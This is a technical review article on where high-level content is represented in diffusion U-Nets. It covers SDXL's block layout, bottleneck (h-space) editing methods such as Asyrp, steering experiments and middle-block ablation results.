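# Where high-level content sits in a diffusion model's U-Net, and how it is located

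## The parts of the U-Net and what it means for one to carry a concept

A latent diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Stable Diffusion works this way, and so does its larger successor, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which Podell, English and colleagues introduced in *SDXL* (2023). Both use a U-Net to remove the noise. The U-Net shrinks the image representation along a down path, processes it in a middle block and enlarges it along an up path. Skip connections run directly from the down path to the up path.

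Many accounts of the U-Net place a picture's high-level meaning in the middle block and its detail in the surrounding blocks. Testing this idea requires attention to the architecture, because SDXL's U-Net differs from its predecessors in the middle. It also requires defining what it means for a block to "carry" a concept, since the phrase could refer to at least three different claims.

### From noise to image

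*What the DAAM* (2022), a study of attention in Stable Diffusion, describes a latent diffusion model as three components. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. An autoencoder converts between pictures and latents, which are much smaller arrays of numbers. The third component, the U-Net, works only on latents. The autoencoder shortens each side of the picture by a factor of eight, so a 1024×1024-pixel picture corresponds to a latent of 128×128 positions with four numbers at each.

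During training, the developers take the latent z₀ of a real picture and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The time step t sets the mix of picture and noise in the noisy latent z_t, from almost all picture at a low t to almost all noise at a high t. The U-Net learns to estimate the noise ε from z_t, t and the encoded prompt c, and its training loss is the squared error between the true and estimated noise. SDXL's training uses 1,000 noise levels.

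To generate an image, the sampler draws a latent of pure noise, runs the U-Net, removes part of the estimated noise, and repeats at a lower time step. Podell and colleagues used 50 steps for their comparison images; SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL, needs only one to four. The autoencoder then decodes the final latent into pixels. Each run of the U-Net takes in a noisy latent and returns a noise estimate of the same shape. The network recomputes every activation at each step, so locating a concept involves asking at which steps it is present as well as where in the network.

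The prompt enters through cross-attention layers. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, gives the operation as:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q = W_Q · φ(z_t),  K = W_K · τ(y),  V = W_V · τ(y)

Here φ(z_t) is the image activation inside the U-Net, with one row for each position, and τ(y) is the encoded prompt, with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word). The three W matrices are learned, and d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ gives a score to every pairing of an image position with a token. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the value vectors. In a layer that works at 32×32, for example, each of the 1,024 positions receives its own weighted average of the value vectors for SDXL's 77 tokens.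 Keys and values depend on the prompt alone, so an experimenter can give one layer a different prompt without changing the prompt for the others, an intervention called a prompt swap.

SDXL has a second, coarser route for text. Podell and colleagues condition the U-Net on a single pooled vector that summarises the whole prompt. The code merges this vector with the time-step encoding and passes the result to every residual block. Swapping the prompt only in the cross-attention layers leaves this route unchanged.

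Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), runs the U-Net twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler then amplifies the difference between the two noise estimates by a chosen factor, which makes images match the prompt more closely but vary less.

### One pass through SDXL

Most of the U-Net consists of residual blocks and attention blocks. *BK-SDM* (2023), a project to compress Stable Diffusion, describes a residual block as two 3×3 convolutions that also take in the time step, and an attention block as self-attention, cross-attention and a small feed-forward network in sequence. Self-attention lets image positions exchange information, and cross-attention brings in the prompt. SDXL stacks several of these three-part layers. Podell and colleagues call each layer a transformer block, whereas Frenkel,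 Vinker and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Style-Content Separation using B-LoRA*, and Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, use that term for the whole stack. The second usage is more useful for locating concepts, because most experiments intervene on whole stacks.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, distributes a configuration file for SDXL that specifies the U-Net's layers and their order. For a 1024-pixel picture, a first convolution widens the latent from 4 to 320 channels at 128×128, and two residual blocks without attention follow. The network then halves the resolution to 64×64 and doubles the channels to 640. At this resolution, a two-layer transformer block follows each of two residual blocks. The last stage of the down path works at 32×32 with 1,280 channels, and a ten-layer transformer block follows each of its two residual blocks.

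The middle block keeps both the resolution and the channel count. It consists of a residual block, a transformer block of ten layers (mid.0) and another residual block. The up path repeats the levels of the down path in reverse, with three residual blocks per level instead of two. It has three ten-layer transformer blocks at 32×32, three two-layer ones at 64×64 and, like the down path, no attention at 128×128. A final convolution brings the channel count back to four.

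The configuration gives the number of transformer layers per level as 1, 2 and 10, while Podell and colleagues give 0, 2 and 10. A reply to Sahiljain314 in *Discrepancy between number of transformer layers in config and paper*, a thread on the model's discussion page, explains that the top level is of a type that has no transformer layers, so the code ignores the 1.

The table lists all 11 transformer blocks in the order they run. The numbers in their names start from 0, so down.2.1 is the second transformer block at the third level of the down path.

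| Transformer block | Resolution (1024-pixel picture) | Cross-attention layers | Layer numbers | Number in Frenkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.1.0 | 64×64 | 2 | 0–1 | – |
| down.1.1 | 64×64 | 2 | 2–3 | – |
| down.2.0 | 32×32 | 10 | 4–13 | 1 |
| down.2.1 | 32×32 | 10 | 14–23 | 2 |
| mid.0 | 32×32 | 10 | 24–33 | 3 |
| up.0.0 | 32×32 | 10 | 34–43 | 4 |
| up.0.1 | 32×32 | 10 | 44–53 | 5 |
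| up.0.2 | 32×32 | 10 | 54–63 | 6 |
| up.1.0 | 64×64 | 2 | 64–65 | – |
| up.1.1 | 64×64 | 2 | 66–67 | – |
| up.1.2 | 64×64 | 2 | 68–69 | – |

Layer numbering differs between papers. For example, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) indexes the layers from 1 in its formulas, which would shift every number in the table by one.

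Sixty of the 70 cross-attention layers work at 32×32, and only ten of those sixty are in the middle block. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is arranged differently. Its usual 512-pixel-wide image gives a 64×64 latent, and its U-Net has four levels: 64×64, 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8. *P+* (2023), a study of the closely related version 1.4, counts 16 cross-attention layers. Each of the three upper levels has two on the way down and three on the way up, and the 8×8 level has one. The default settings in Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* put that one in the middle block and give the lowest level of the down path no attention.

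Podell and colleagues removed the 8×8 level from SDXL for efficiency and moved most of the attention to the new lowest level. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes the same shift when comparing SDXL with Stable Diffusion 2, which spreads its attention evenly over three levels. The U-Net grew from 860 million to 2.6 billion parameters.

The bottleneck, the point of lowest resolution, is much larger in SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the activation there holds 1,280 × 8 × 8 numbers, about 82,000, and each position stands for a sixty-fourth of the picture. In SDXL it holds 1,280 × 32 × 32, about 1.3 million, and each position stands for roughly a thousandth, so there is much less pressure to summarise the scene. The models also differ in which blocks work at the lowest resolution. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the middle block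 has the only attention layer at that resolution, so a finding about the bottleneck is close to a finding about the middle block. In SDXL six transformer blocks share that resolution, so a finding about the bottleneck may not hold for the middle block alone.

### Skip connections

Skip connections preserve fine detail that the narrowing would destroy if the middle block were the only route from the down path to the up path. At each stage of the up path, the network concatenates an activation stored on the down path with the current one along the channel axis, as *SD-Acc* (2025) describes for Stable Diffusion, and passes both to the next residual block. SDXL has nine such connections, one for each residual block of the up path. The first carries the output of down.2.1 to the entrance of up.0.0, so what down.2.1 contributes can reach the up path even if the middle block does nothing useful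 with it.

*FreeU* (2023), which improves samples by rescaling parts of the U-Net, found that the skip connections carry mostly high-frequency information, such as edges and fine texture. In *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also multiplied different parts by a constant, but during chosen stretches of denoising. Strengthening the skip connections in the middle and late steps sharpened edges, while strengthening the inputs to the up path raised brightness and tone. In the early steps, scaling either one mainly changed what the picture showed.

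Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, got a rather different result by swapping activations instead of scaling them. Using Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, they stored the skip activations from generating one picture and substituted them for the corresponding ones while generating a second. They did this for four groups of three connections each. Swapping the group nearest the bottleneck had little effect. Swapping the next group, which includes connections at 16×16, transferred the first picture's spatial layout to the second. In their example, the result had the silhouette of the elephant from the first picture and the stripes of the zebra from the second. Swapping the third group produced incoherent distortions, and swapping the outermost group acted much like blending pixels. Swapping the bottleneck activation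 itself made almost no visible difference.

These results can be reconciled. Scaling strengthens or weakens an existing signal, whereas swapping replaces it with a signal about another scene, so a skip connection can hold layout information that scaling does not disturb. Schaerf and colleagues' evidence on the individual groups consists mainly of example pictures and comes from the older architecture, but it counts against the idea that skip connections transmit only detail and leave the layout to the middle block.

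### State and update

A transformer block does not replace the activation it receives. It computes a correction and adds it. Surkov and colleagues write this as

D_out = D_in + T(D_in, c)

where D_in and D_out are the activations before and after the block, c is the encoded prompt, and T is everything the block computes. D_in and D_out are states: they contain the accumulated work of all earlier parts of the network. T(D_in, c) is the update, the contribution of this block alone.

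Suppose the state at one image position had only two numbers, the first high where there is a dog and the second high where something is red. The state before the block is (5.0, 0.5) and the update is (0.2, 3.0), so the state after the block is (5.2, 3.5). The block supplied only 0.2 of the 5.2, but someone who inspects only the state after the block will clearly find a dog there and could wrongly conclude that the block deals with dogs. If an experimenter sets the update to zero, the state stays at (5.0, 0.5), so the dog remains and the red is lost. If the experimenter instead replaces the whole state with one from a picture of a grey wall, say (0.1, 0.2), both are lost.

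Real activations have 1,280 numbers at each position, and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning. A small update may also be important, because it may have a large effect on later blocks. And the update depends on the state, so the block may have added red at this position only because earlier blocks had put a dog there.

What an experiment on the middle of the network can show depends on whether it changes a state or an update. Edits in h-space, the space of bottleneck activations, change a state, which combines the output of the down path with whatever the middle block has added. Setting the update of mid.0 to zero tests one transformer block and leaves the two residual blocks around it in place. Removing the entire middle block is a third intervention and may give different results.

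### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that a block carries a concept may mean that an observer can read the concept from the block's activation, that changing the block changes the concept in the picture, or that the model cannot produce the concept without the block. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that research on language models has often used evidence for one kind of claim to support another.

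The usual tool for reading a concept is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists several reasons why an accurate probe proves less than it seems to. The probe may have learned something that merely tends to accompany the concept or, if it is flexible enough, it may have fit noise. Even if the probe has found the concept itself, later layers may not use it.

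*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports this gap in a small vision transformer that Huang and Chang trained to count black shapes on a grid. They trained probes to read the count from each layer. They also used activation patching, copying activations from a picture with one count into the run for a picture with another, and checked whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes read the count from the image patches containing objects with more than 90 per cent accuracy, yet patching those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on the same patches, but patching changed the answer. The network is a classifier working on synthetic pictures, so we can't infer from it how often such gaps occur in a diffusion U-Net. The experiment does show that probe accuracy and causal influence can differ in either direction.

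To test the second claim, researchers change the prompt the block receives, the activation it produces, or its weights, and look at how the picture changes. A common way to change the weights is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small addition BA, so that W = W₀ + BA. Because B and A are long, thin matrices, a rank-4 addition to a 1,280×1,280 matrix has about 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 1.6 million.

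A positive result shows that the concept can be controlled through the block, but not that the block is necessary, since several blocks may allow such control. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this point. Apart from a shared factor, the effect of patching a component depends on how much its value differs between the two inputs, while the effect of removing it depends on how large its value is in the run under study. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

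As a toy example, suppose a picture turns into a tiger whenever the total evidence for "tiger" exceeds 1, and three blocks each supply 2 when the prompt asks for a tiger. Inserting any one block's tiger contribution into a picture of a rabbit is enough to produce a tiger. Removing any one block's contribution from the tiger picture leaves a total of 4, so the picture still shows a tiger. An experimenter will therefore find three tiger blocks if they only test insertion, but none if they only test removal.

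Components that act in sequence cause a different mismatch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives a language-model example in which restoring one neuron's output in a corrupted run brings back the correct behaviour. Corrupting parts of a clean run instead identifies that neuron along with an attention head and the word embeddings that feed it. The earlier parts are necessary, but their influence passes through the neuron, so restoring the neuron is enough. Causal tracing corrupts the prompt and then restores one layer at a time, so it can miss necessary earlier parts in the same way.

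Ablation, the removal of a component, is the natural test of the third claim, but a component can be necessary for drawing something without carrying its concept. The model needs the U-Net's first convolution to draw any tiger, yet nobody would say that this layer carries the concept of a tiger. Ablation is therefore informative about a concept only when it leaves the rest of the picture intact.

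### High-level content, detail and style

The division between high-level content and detail, the other half of the common account, is no better defined. Papers on diffusion models generally use "high-level content" to mean the identity of the objects, the composition of the scene and what is happening in it, and "detail" to mean texture, colour and local parts such as a collar or a button. Many authors use a slightly different pair, content and style. Frenkel and colleagues define content as semantic information and structure, and style as visual features such as colours and textures. Schaerf and colleagues define them similarly but admit in a footnote that the terms have no precise meaning.

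Style is hard to classify because a painter's style affects the whole canvas, as composition does, but consists largely of colour and brushwork, which count as detail. It can also add objects. When Schaerf and colleagues restyled a picture of a horse as an Impressionist painting, the horse kept its shape and posture, but a field of poppies appeared around it. Depending on the prompts, a block that controls "style" in one paper may therefore control little more than the palette in another.

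Measurement adds to the difficulty. Most of the experiments on U-Net blocks rely on the CLIP score. CLIP is a model that maps pictures and texts to vectors in a shared space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vector x of a picture and the vector y of a text:

sim(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

If a researcher gives one block the prompt "a photo of a tiger" and all others "a photo of a bunny", a higher similarity score with the tiger prompt suggests that the block influences the object. Basu and colleagues also treat a drop in the similarity score with the original prompt as a sign that a style or an object has gone.

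The CLIP score is only as reliable as CLIP's sensitivity to the property being measured. Frenkel and colleagues found that CLIP registered changes of colour better than changes of style, so they used colour as a stand-in for style when comparing blocks. The score can also miss differences that are obvious to people. In a user study by Podell and colleagues, participants chose SDXL's pictures far more often than those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but CLIP scores did not reflect the improvement.

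## Editing images through the bottleneck activation

The idea that the bottleneck holds a picture's meaning comes largely from work on image editing. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, turn a single vector into a picture, and moving that vector in a fixed direction can add a smile to almost any face. Diffusion models have no such vector, and changing the noisy image x_t directly tends to distort the result. So Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited the U-Net's bottleneck activation instead. They named the space of these activations h-space and their editing method Asyrp, short for "asymmetric reverse process".

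Asyrp leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas DiffusionCLIP, the main alternative at the time, fine-tuned the whole model for each new edit. The models in these experiments take no text prompt and work directly on pixels, so x_t is a noisy image, not a noisy latent.

### The asymmetric update

Kwon and colleagues generate pictures with DDIM, a deterministic sampler. At each step DDIM uses the noise estimate ε_t twice, first to predict the clean picture and then to put some of the noise back:

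x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t + D_t

P_t = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_t) / √α_t,  D_t = √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε_t

P_t is the predicted clean picture, and D_t is the noise added to it to reach the next, slightly lower noise level. DDIM adds no fresh randomness, so it can also run in reverse. An editor can convert a photograph into the noise that would generate it, a step called inversion, and then generate the photograph again with a change.

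To make the change, Asyrp runs the U-Net twice at each step. The first run is normal. In the second, Asyrp adds a shift Δh_t to the bottleneck activation h_t, which alters the noise estimate. The altered estimate goes into P_t only, while D_t keeps the original one:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · P_t(ε_t(x_t | h_t + Δh_t)) + D_t(ε_t(x_t))

The reason for this asymmetry is that P_t subtracts the noise estimate and D_t adds it. If both terms used the altered estimate, the two changes would almost cancel. Writing Δε for the change in the noise estimate, the effect on the next picture would be

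Δx_{t−1} = [√(1 − α_{t−1}) − √α_{t−1} · √(1 − α_t) / √α_t] · Δε

When α rises from 0.5 to 0.503 in one step of a 1,000-step sampler, Δε contributes 0.705 Δε through D_t and −0.709 Δε through P_t, for a net change of only −0.004 Δε. The asymmetric update applies Δε only through P_t, so the full −0.709 Δε remains, an effect roughly 170 times as large.

The asymmetry helps but is not essential. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, applied the shift to both terms and still obtained semantic edits. The edits were weaker, but each step needed only one run of the U-Net instead of two. The formula suggests part of the reason the edits still work. If a sampler takes only 40 steps, α may rise from 0.5 to about 0.57 in a single step, and about an eighth of the shift then remains after the cancellation.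 Small remainders can also add up over many steps.

### Adding a smile

Asyrp still needs to know which shift produces a smile. Kwon and colleagues find it with CLIP and two short texts, "face" and "smiling face". Let ΔT be the difference between CLIP's vectors for the two texts, and ΔI the difference between its vectors for the edited and the original predicted picture. The training loss is

L = λ_CLIP · (1 − ΔI·ΔT / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)) + λ_recon · |P_edit − P_source|

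The first term is smallest when the picture moves through CLIP's space in the same direction as the text. The second penalises every change to the predicted picture, which discourages unnecessary ones. For the smile edit, the two weights are 0.8 and about 2.7.

Optimising a separate shift for every time step is slow and sensitive to the learning rate, so Kwon and colleagues train a small network of two 1×1 convolutions to predict the shift Δh_t from h_t and the time step. Training on 1,000 images takes about 20 minutes on three RTX 3090 graphics cards.

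Editing a photograph begins with inversion. The sampler then applies the asymmetric update with the smile shift from t = 1,000 down to t = 513. It denoises normally until t = 167, then injects a little fresh noise over the remaining steps to improve fine detail. The edit therefore takes place entirely in the noisier half of the process, where the model determines the high-level content. Kwon and colleagues chose the end of the editing interval with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. They stop editing when the predicted clean picture normally comes within 0.33 of the original. They extend the interval for larger changes, to t = 446 for turning a face into a Pixar character and to t = 321 for turning it into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait.

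### What the edits showed

Kwon and colleagues tested Asyrp on models trained on images of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits, with three different U-Net designs. They changed expression, age and hair, and made dogs smile. They also turned churches into factories and department stores, and faces into Neanderthals, although the training images included none of these.

Eighty participants compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP on 40 sets of pictures. They preferred Asyrp overall in 95 per cent of judgements for smiling and sad faces, 63 per cent for Pixar characters and Neanderthals, and 77 per cent for churches. On smiles, Asyrp also scored higher on directional CLIP similarity (0.921 against 0.813), which its own training loss is designed to increase. DiffusionCLIP kept the regions of the face slightly more consistent, at 91.4 against 89.0 per cent. These comparisons between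 two methods are good evidence that Asyrp works, but they give little evidence about where in the U-Net an edit should go.

The argument for h-space as a semantic space depends more on how the shifts behave:

- **Consistency across images.** A shift optimised on one face produces the same change on others. Averaging the shifts from 20 faces gives almost identical results.
- **Linearity.** Scaling a shift scales the change. Reversing its sign reduces the smile, although training never included negative values, and adding shifts for different attributes combines their effects.
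- **Consistency across time steps.** One constant shift, averaged over the whole editing interval, works nearly as well as a separate shift for each step.
- **Robustness.** Random shifts as large as the smile shift leave the picture realistic, whereas random changes of comparable strength to the noise estimate severely distort it.

Most of this evidence is example pictures, and the regularities are approximate. A constant shift sometimes altered the hair slightly. The shift for a given attribute drifted further from its average as denoising went on. Differences between images were more noticeable for edits toward subjects outside the training domain, such as Neanderthals.

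In one experiment, Kwon and colleagues compared layer 8, the middle block's output, with the other layers. They trained the shift network at each of the others to produce the same edit, tuning the loss weights for each. Shifts at layers 1 to 6 had hardly any visible effect, and shifts after layer 9 caused severe artefacts. Layer 8 worked best, but layers 7 and 9 also produced the desired change, though good settings were harder to find. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for choosing the deepest part of the network over the outer layers than for choosing the middle block over its neighbours.

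### Finding directions without CLIP

Haas and colleagues showed that several methods find semantic directions without any text. This matters because directions that existed only because CLIP helped to construct them would reveal less about the diffusion model. The study used a face model whose bottleneck activation has 512 channels at 8×8, or 32,768 numbers per time step.

Haas and colleagues first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They generated many faces, stored the bottleneck activations and computed the components separately for each time step. Several leading components corresponded to pose, gender, age and smiling. Shifts of the same size in random directions changed the picture only slightly, and larger shifts degraded it.

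Principal components capture what varies across many faces, so they tend to miss small local changes such as closing an eye. To find these, Haas and colleagues looked for the shifts in h_t that most alter the noise estimate for one picture. These shifts are the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian ∂ε_t/∂h_t, a matrix that measures how sensitive the noise estimate is to each number in h_t. The matrix is too large to compute in full, so they found the vectors by repeated multiplication. The resulting directions opened and closed eyes and mouths or raised eyebrows, with similar effects on other faces. A mask over part of the picture restricts the search to changes in that region.

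With labels the procedure is simpler still. A classifier picks out generated faces with and without some attribute, and the direction is the average difference between their bottleneck activations:

v = (1/n) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

For smiling, a few labelled examples were enough with h_t, but applying the same formula to the initial noise x_T required more than 200. Both calculations use the same faces and labels, so the difference comes from how each space represents the attribute.

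The directions are not cleanly separated, however. In a test on 100 faces, repeated ten times, Haas and colleagues used CLIP as a classifier to measure the side effects of each edit. The direction for glasses changed the glasses score by 0.32 but the age score by 0.68 and the gender score by 0.66, presumably because glasses go with older men in the training data. They corrected for this by subtracting the part of one direction that lies along another:

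v_{1⊥2} = v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩ / ‖v₂‖²) · v₂

After this correction for all the other attributes, the effect on glasses was 0.38, and the effects on age and gender fell to 0.13 and 0.07. The effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, so the correction was incomplete.

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a network to find directions without labels. Their method generates a picture twice from the same noise, once normally and once with a shift chosen at random from a fixed set. A second network is trained to identify the shift and its strength from the two pictures. Training the two networks together favours shifts with distinct visible effects. At first the system turned every picture into the same meaningless pattern, which made the shifts easy to identify, so Zhang and colleagues added a discriminator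 that penalises unrealistic pictures.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, used the bottleneck only to find edits, which they then applied to the noisy picture x_t itself. They looked for changes to x_t that produce large changes in the U-Net's internal features.

### Recent uses

*GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on Asyrp's three-stage sampling process, and *CASL* (2026) uses Asyrp as a baseline for face editing. Other recent work applies h-space to new tasks.

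Park, Shaheryar and colleagues (2025), in *FLUID*, use it to conceal the identity of a person in a photograph. They optimise a shift for each picture with a loss that pushes the face away from the original identity while preserving attributes such as age and gender. They also question simple addition as a way of applying the shift. In their account, realistic activations lie close to the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, and a straight-line edit leaves that surface. The later normalisation layers bring the activation back, which could explain why linear edits appear to work, but some distortion may remain. Their alternative moves the activation along the surface:

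ẑ = ‖z‖ · (cos θ · z/‖z‖ + sin θ · Δh_proj)

Here z is the original activation, Δh_proj is the part of the normalised shift perpendicular to z, and θ sets the strength of the edit. On two face datasets, FLUID balanced hiding identity with preserving attributes better than earlier methods did.

Removing haze is a different task, because haze is a low-level property of the whole picture. In *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to pairs of hazy and clear photographs and recorded the bottleneck activations of a frozen diffusion model. For each noise level, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the clear picture from its activation, then gave it the hazy picture's activation. At low noise levels the two reconstructions were similar, so the activation mainly reflected the scene. At higher levels the haze dominated,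 and at the highest level neither reconstruction was recognisable. Yang and colleagues therefore feed two activations into a separate dehazing network, one from a low noise level to restore the scene and one from a higher level to identify the haze. The diffusion model is used only to extract features, not to generate a picture.

*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses h-space in a latent diffusion model to guide pictures towards an artist's style. The bottleneck activations of different artists formed separate clusters at all four time steps shown. Together with the dehazing results, this suggests that the bottleneck does not hold only objects and composition. Asyrp, by contrast, seldom changes the overall style or objects away from the main subject, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. The difference may come from the models or from how each method finds its shifts, since an activation can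 contain style even if optimizing a particular loss does not produce a shift that controls it.

### Limits of the evidence

Much of the work on h-space uses models trained on a single category of image, and faces are an unusually favourable case. In collections such as CelebA-HQ, the eyes and mouth occupy nearly the same position in every picture, so a shift at one location of the 8×8 grid affects the same part of every face. Haas and colleagues found the principal components harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms. Editing still worked when Kwon and colleagues tried a model trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, but the space was not divided neatly by category. For example, a single orange, several oranges and a cut orange had different representations.

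The bottleneck determines only part of the picture. Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two faces at every time step while keeping the initial noise and all later random noise fixed. This swapped gender and other high-level attributes but not the backgrounds, probably because the skip connections carry background information. In *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) turned this swap into a method for inserting the content of one picture into another.

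Another limit is that Asyrp changes the bottleneck activation itself, not the middle block's update to it. A successful edit therefore shows that the later layers respond to a semantic signal at this point, but not that the middle block produced the signal. Edits at layers 7 and 9 also succeeded, which is a reason for caution about attributing the signal to the middle block.

The clearest numerical comparison of locations favours the neighbours. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, worked with an unconditional model of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel pictures in ten classes. For each class they learned one direction from labelled pictures and added it to the activation of a single block during generation. A separate classifier then judged whether the result belonged to the intended class:

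| Location of the shift | Resolution | Pictures in the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Late block of the down path | 8×8 | 97.9% |
| Middle block | 4×4 | 47.4% |
| Block of the up path | 8×8 | 95.4% |

Steering at the middle block did work, since chance would be 10 per cent, but only half as often. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The 4×4 grid has little room for spatial detail, and unedited information from the skip connections may dilute a change made at the bottleneck. A change at the end of the down path avoids the second problem because it travels through both the bottleneck and a skip connection. A lack of class information is a less likely explanation, because the class signal measured by linear probes in the same model was strongest in the 4×4 and 8×8 blocks.

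This result does not directly contradict Kwon and colleagues. They altered attributes of an existing face with a shift that adapted to each picture and time step, applied at an 8×8 bottleneck. Wang and colleagues had to produce a whole object of a given class with one fixed direction. Still, the bottleneck's advantage clearly depends on the model, the task and the form of the shift.

### Stable Diffusion and SDXL

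Kwon and colleagues warned that h-space might have a different meaning in latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. One reason to expect a difference is that these models can take in text before the bottleneck. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025), which probes the U-Net's bottleneck and output, notes that CLIP's text features enter the network before the bottleneck. Semantic information found at the bottleneck may therefore come from the text encoder through the down path.

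The best evidence for a semantic bottleneck in a text-to-image model comes from Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Decoding Diffusion*. They recorded the middle block's output for prompts describing people in ten professions, with and without words for gender, using the same random seeds. They then measured the cosine distance from the neutral prompt's activation to the female and male versions. For pilots, the female version was further away than the male version by 0.047, and 1.7 per cent of the pictures from neutral prompts showed women. For teachers, the two distances were almost equal, and 58 per cent of the pictures showed women. Across all ten professions, the correlation between how much further away the female version was and the percentage of pictures showing women works out at about −0.86.

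Zeng and colleagues also used the activations to steer image generation. They clustered the activations for thousands of food captions and added a cluster's average to the activation for "a photo of food". Depending on the cluster, the picture gained a square plate, bread or a pot, and combining two clusters produced a square pot. These are individual examples, and the correlation shows only that the activation reflects what the model is about to draw. Neither result separates the middle block's contribution from that of the down path, which has already processed the prompt.

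Schaerf and colleagues found that replacing the bottleneck activation in Stable Diffusion has an almost invisible effect, which they contrast with earlier findings on face models. This suggests that the exchange of high-level attributes seen in faces does not automatically carry over to Stable Diffusion. Steering with a strong added shift could still work, because an editor can make the shift as large as needed, whereas a replacement is limited to values from another ordinary picture.

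The broader claim has nonetheless spread. *MONKEY* (2025), which introduces a method for personalising image generators, states in its background section that U-Nets in general extract semantic content in their central layers and style in earlier ones. Its citations include Haas and colleagues, whose evidence comes from unconditional models, and Schaerf and colleagues, who found almost no effect at the bottleneck.

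Few published tests appear to steer or probe SDXL's middle block by itself. The most direct support for the block's importance is in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025), an essay that compares several models by inserting one image's activations into the generation of another, layer by layer. It places SDXL's most critical layers in the bottleneck and the early up path, whereas those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 are late in the down path. The essay reports this in a single sentence without effect sizes. Because the procedure replaces activations, an influential activation at the middle block could also be carrying content computed earlier, in down.2.1.

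SDXL's architecture also makes it risky to extrapolate from the older results. Its bottleneck activation has 40 times as many numbers as the one Haas and colleagues studied, and objects can appear anywhere on its 32×32 grid, so a fixed shift that edits the mouth in one image may miss it in another.

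## What happens when the middle block is removed or bypassed

Edits at the bottleneck don't show whether the middle block put the meaning there. Deleting the block tests its contribution more directly. Most researchers who have tried this wanted a smaller, faster model and had little interest in where meaning is located. They mainly measured overall picture quality, and nearly all retrained the network after deleting the block.

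### Deleting the block from Stable Diffusion

*BK-SDM* includes a rare test in which the researchers removed the whole middle block from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without retraining the model. The block consists of two residual blocks with an attention block between them. Its input and output have the same shape, so the output of the down path can pass straight to the up path. The researchers then generated images for 30,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

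| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net parameters | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 859.5 million | 13.05 | 36.76 |
| Without the middle block | 762.5 million (−11.3%) | 15.60 | 32.33 |

Both scores rely on Inception, a network that classifies photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares Inception's features for generated pictures (g) with its features for real ones (r), summarising each collection by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ:

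FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The Inception Score needs no real pictures:

IS = exp( E_x [ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

Here p(y|x) is the probability the classifier assigns to class y for picture x, p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over all pictures, and KL measures how much the two distributions differ. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes.

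*BK-SDM* calls the impact of removing the middle block minor, although FID rose by about a fifth and the Inception Score fell by about an eighth. Neither score takes the prompt into account. If a model shuffled its pictures among the captions, so that a request for a train produced a giraffe, both scores would stay the same. Subtler losses, such as drawing two animals side by side when one should be chasing the other, would probably barely change them either. The scores therefore show that Stable Diffusion still produces varied and fairly realistic pictures without its middle block, but not that the pictures match their prompts.

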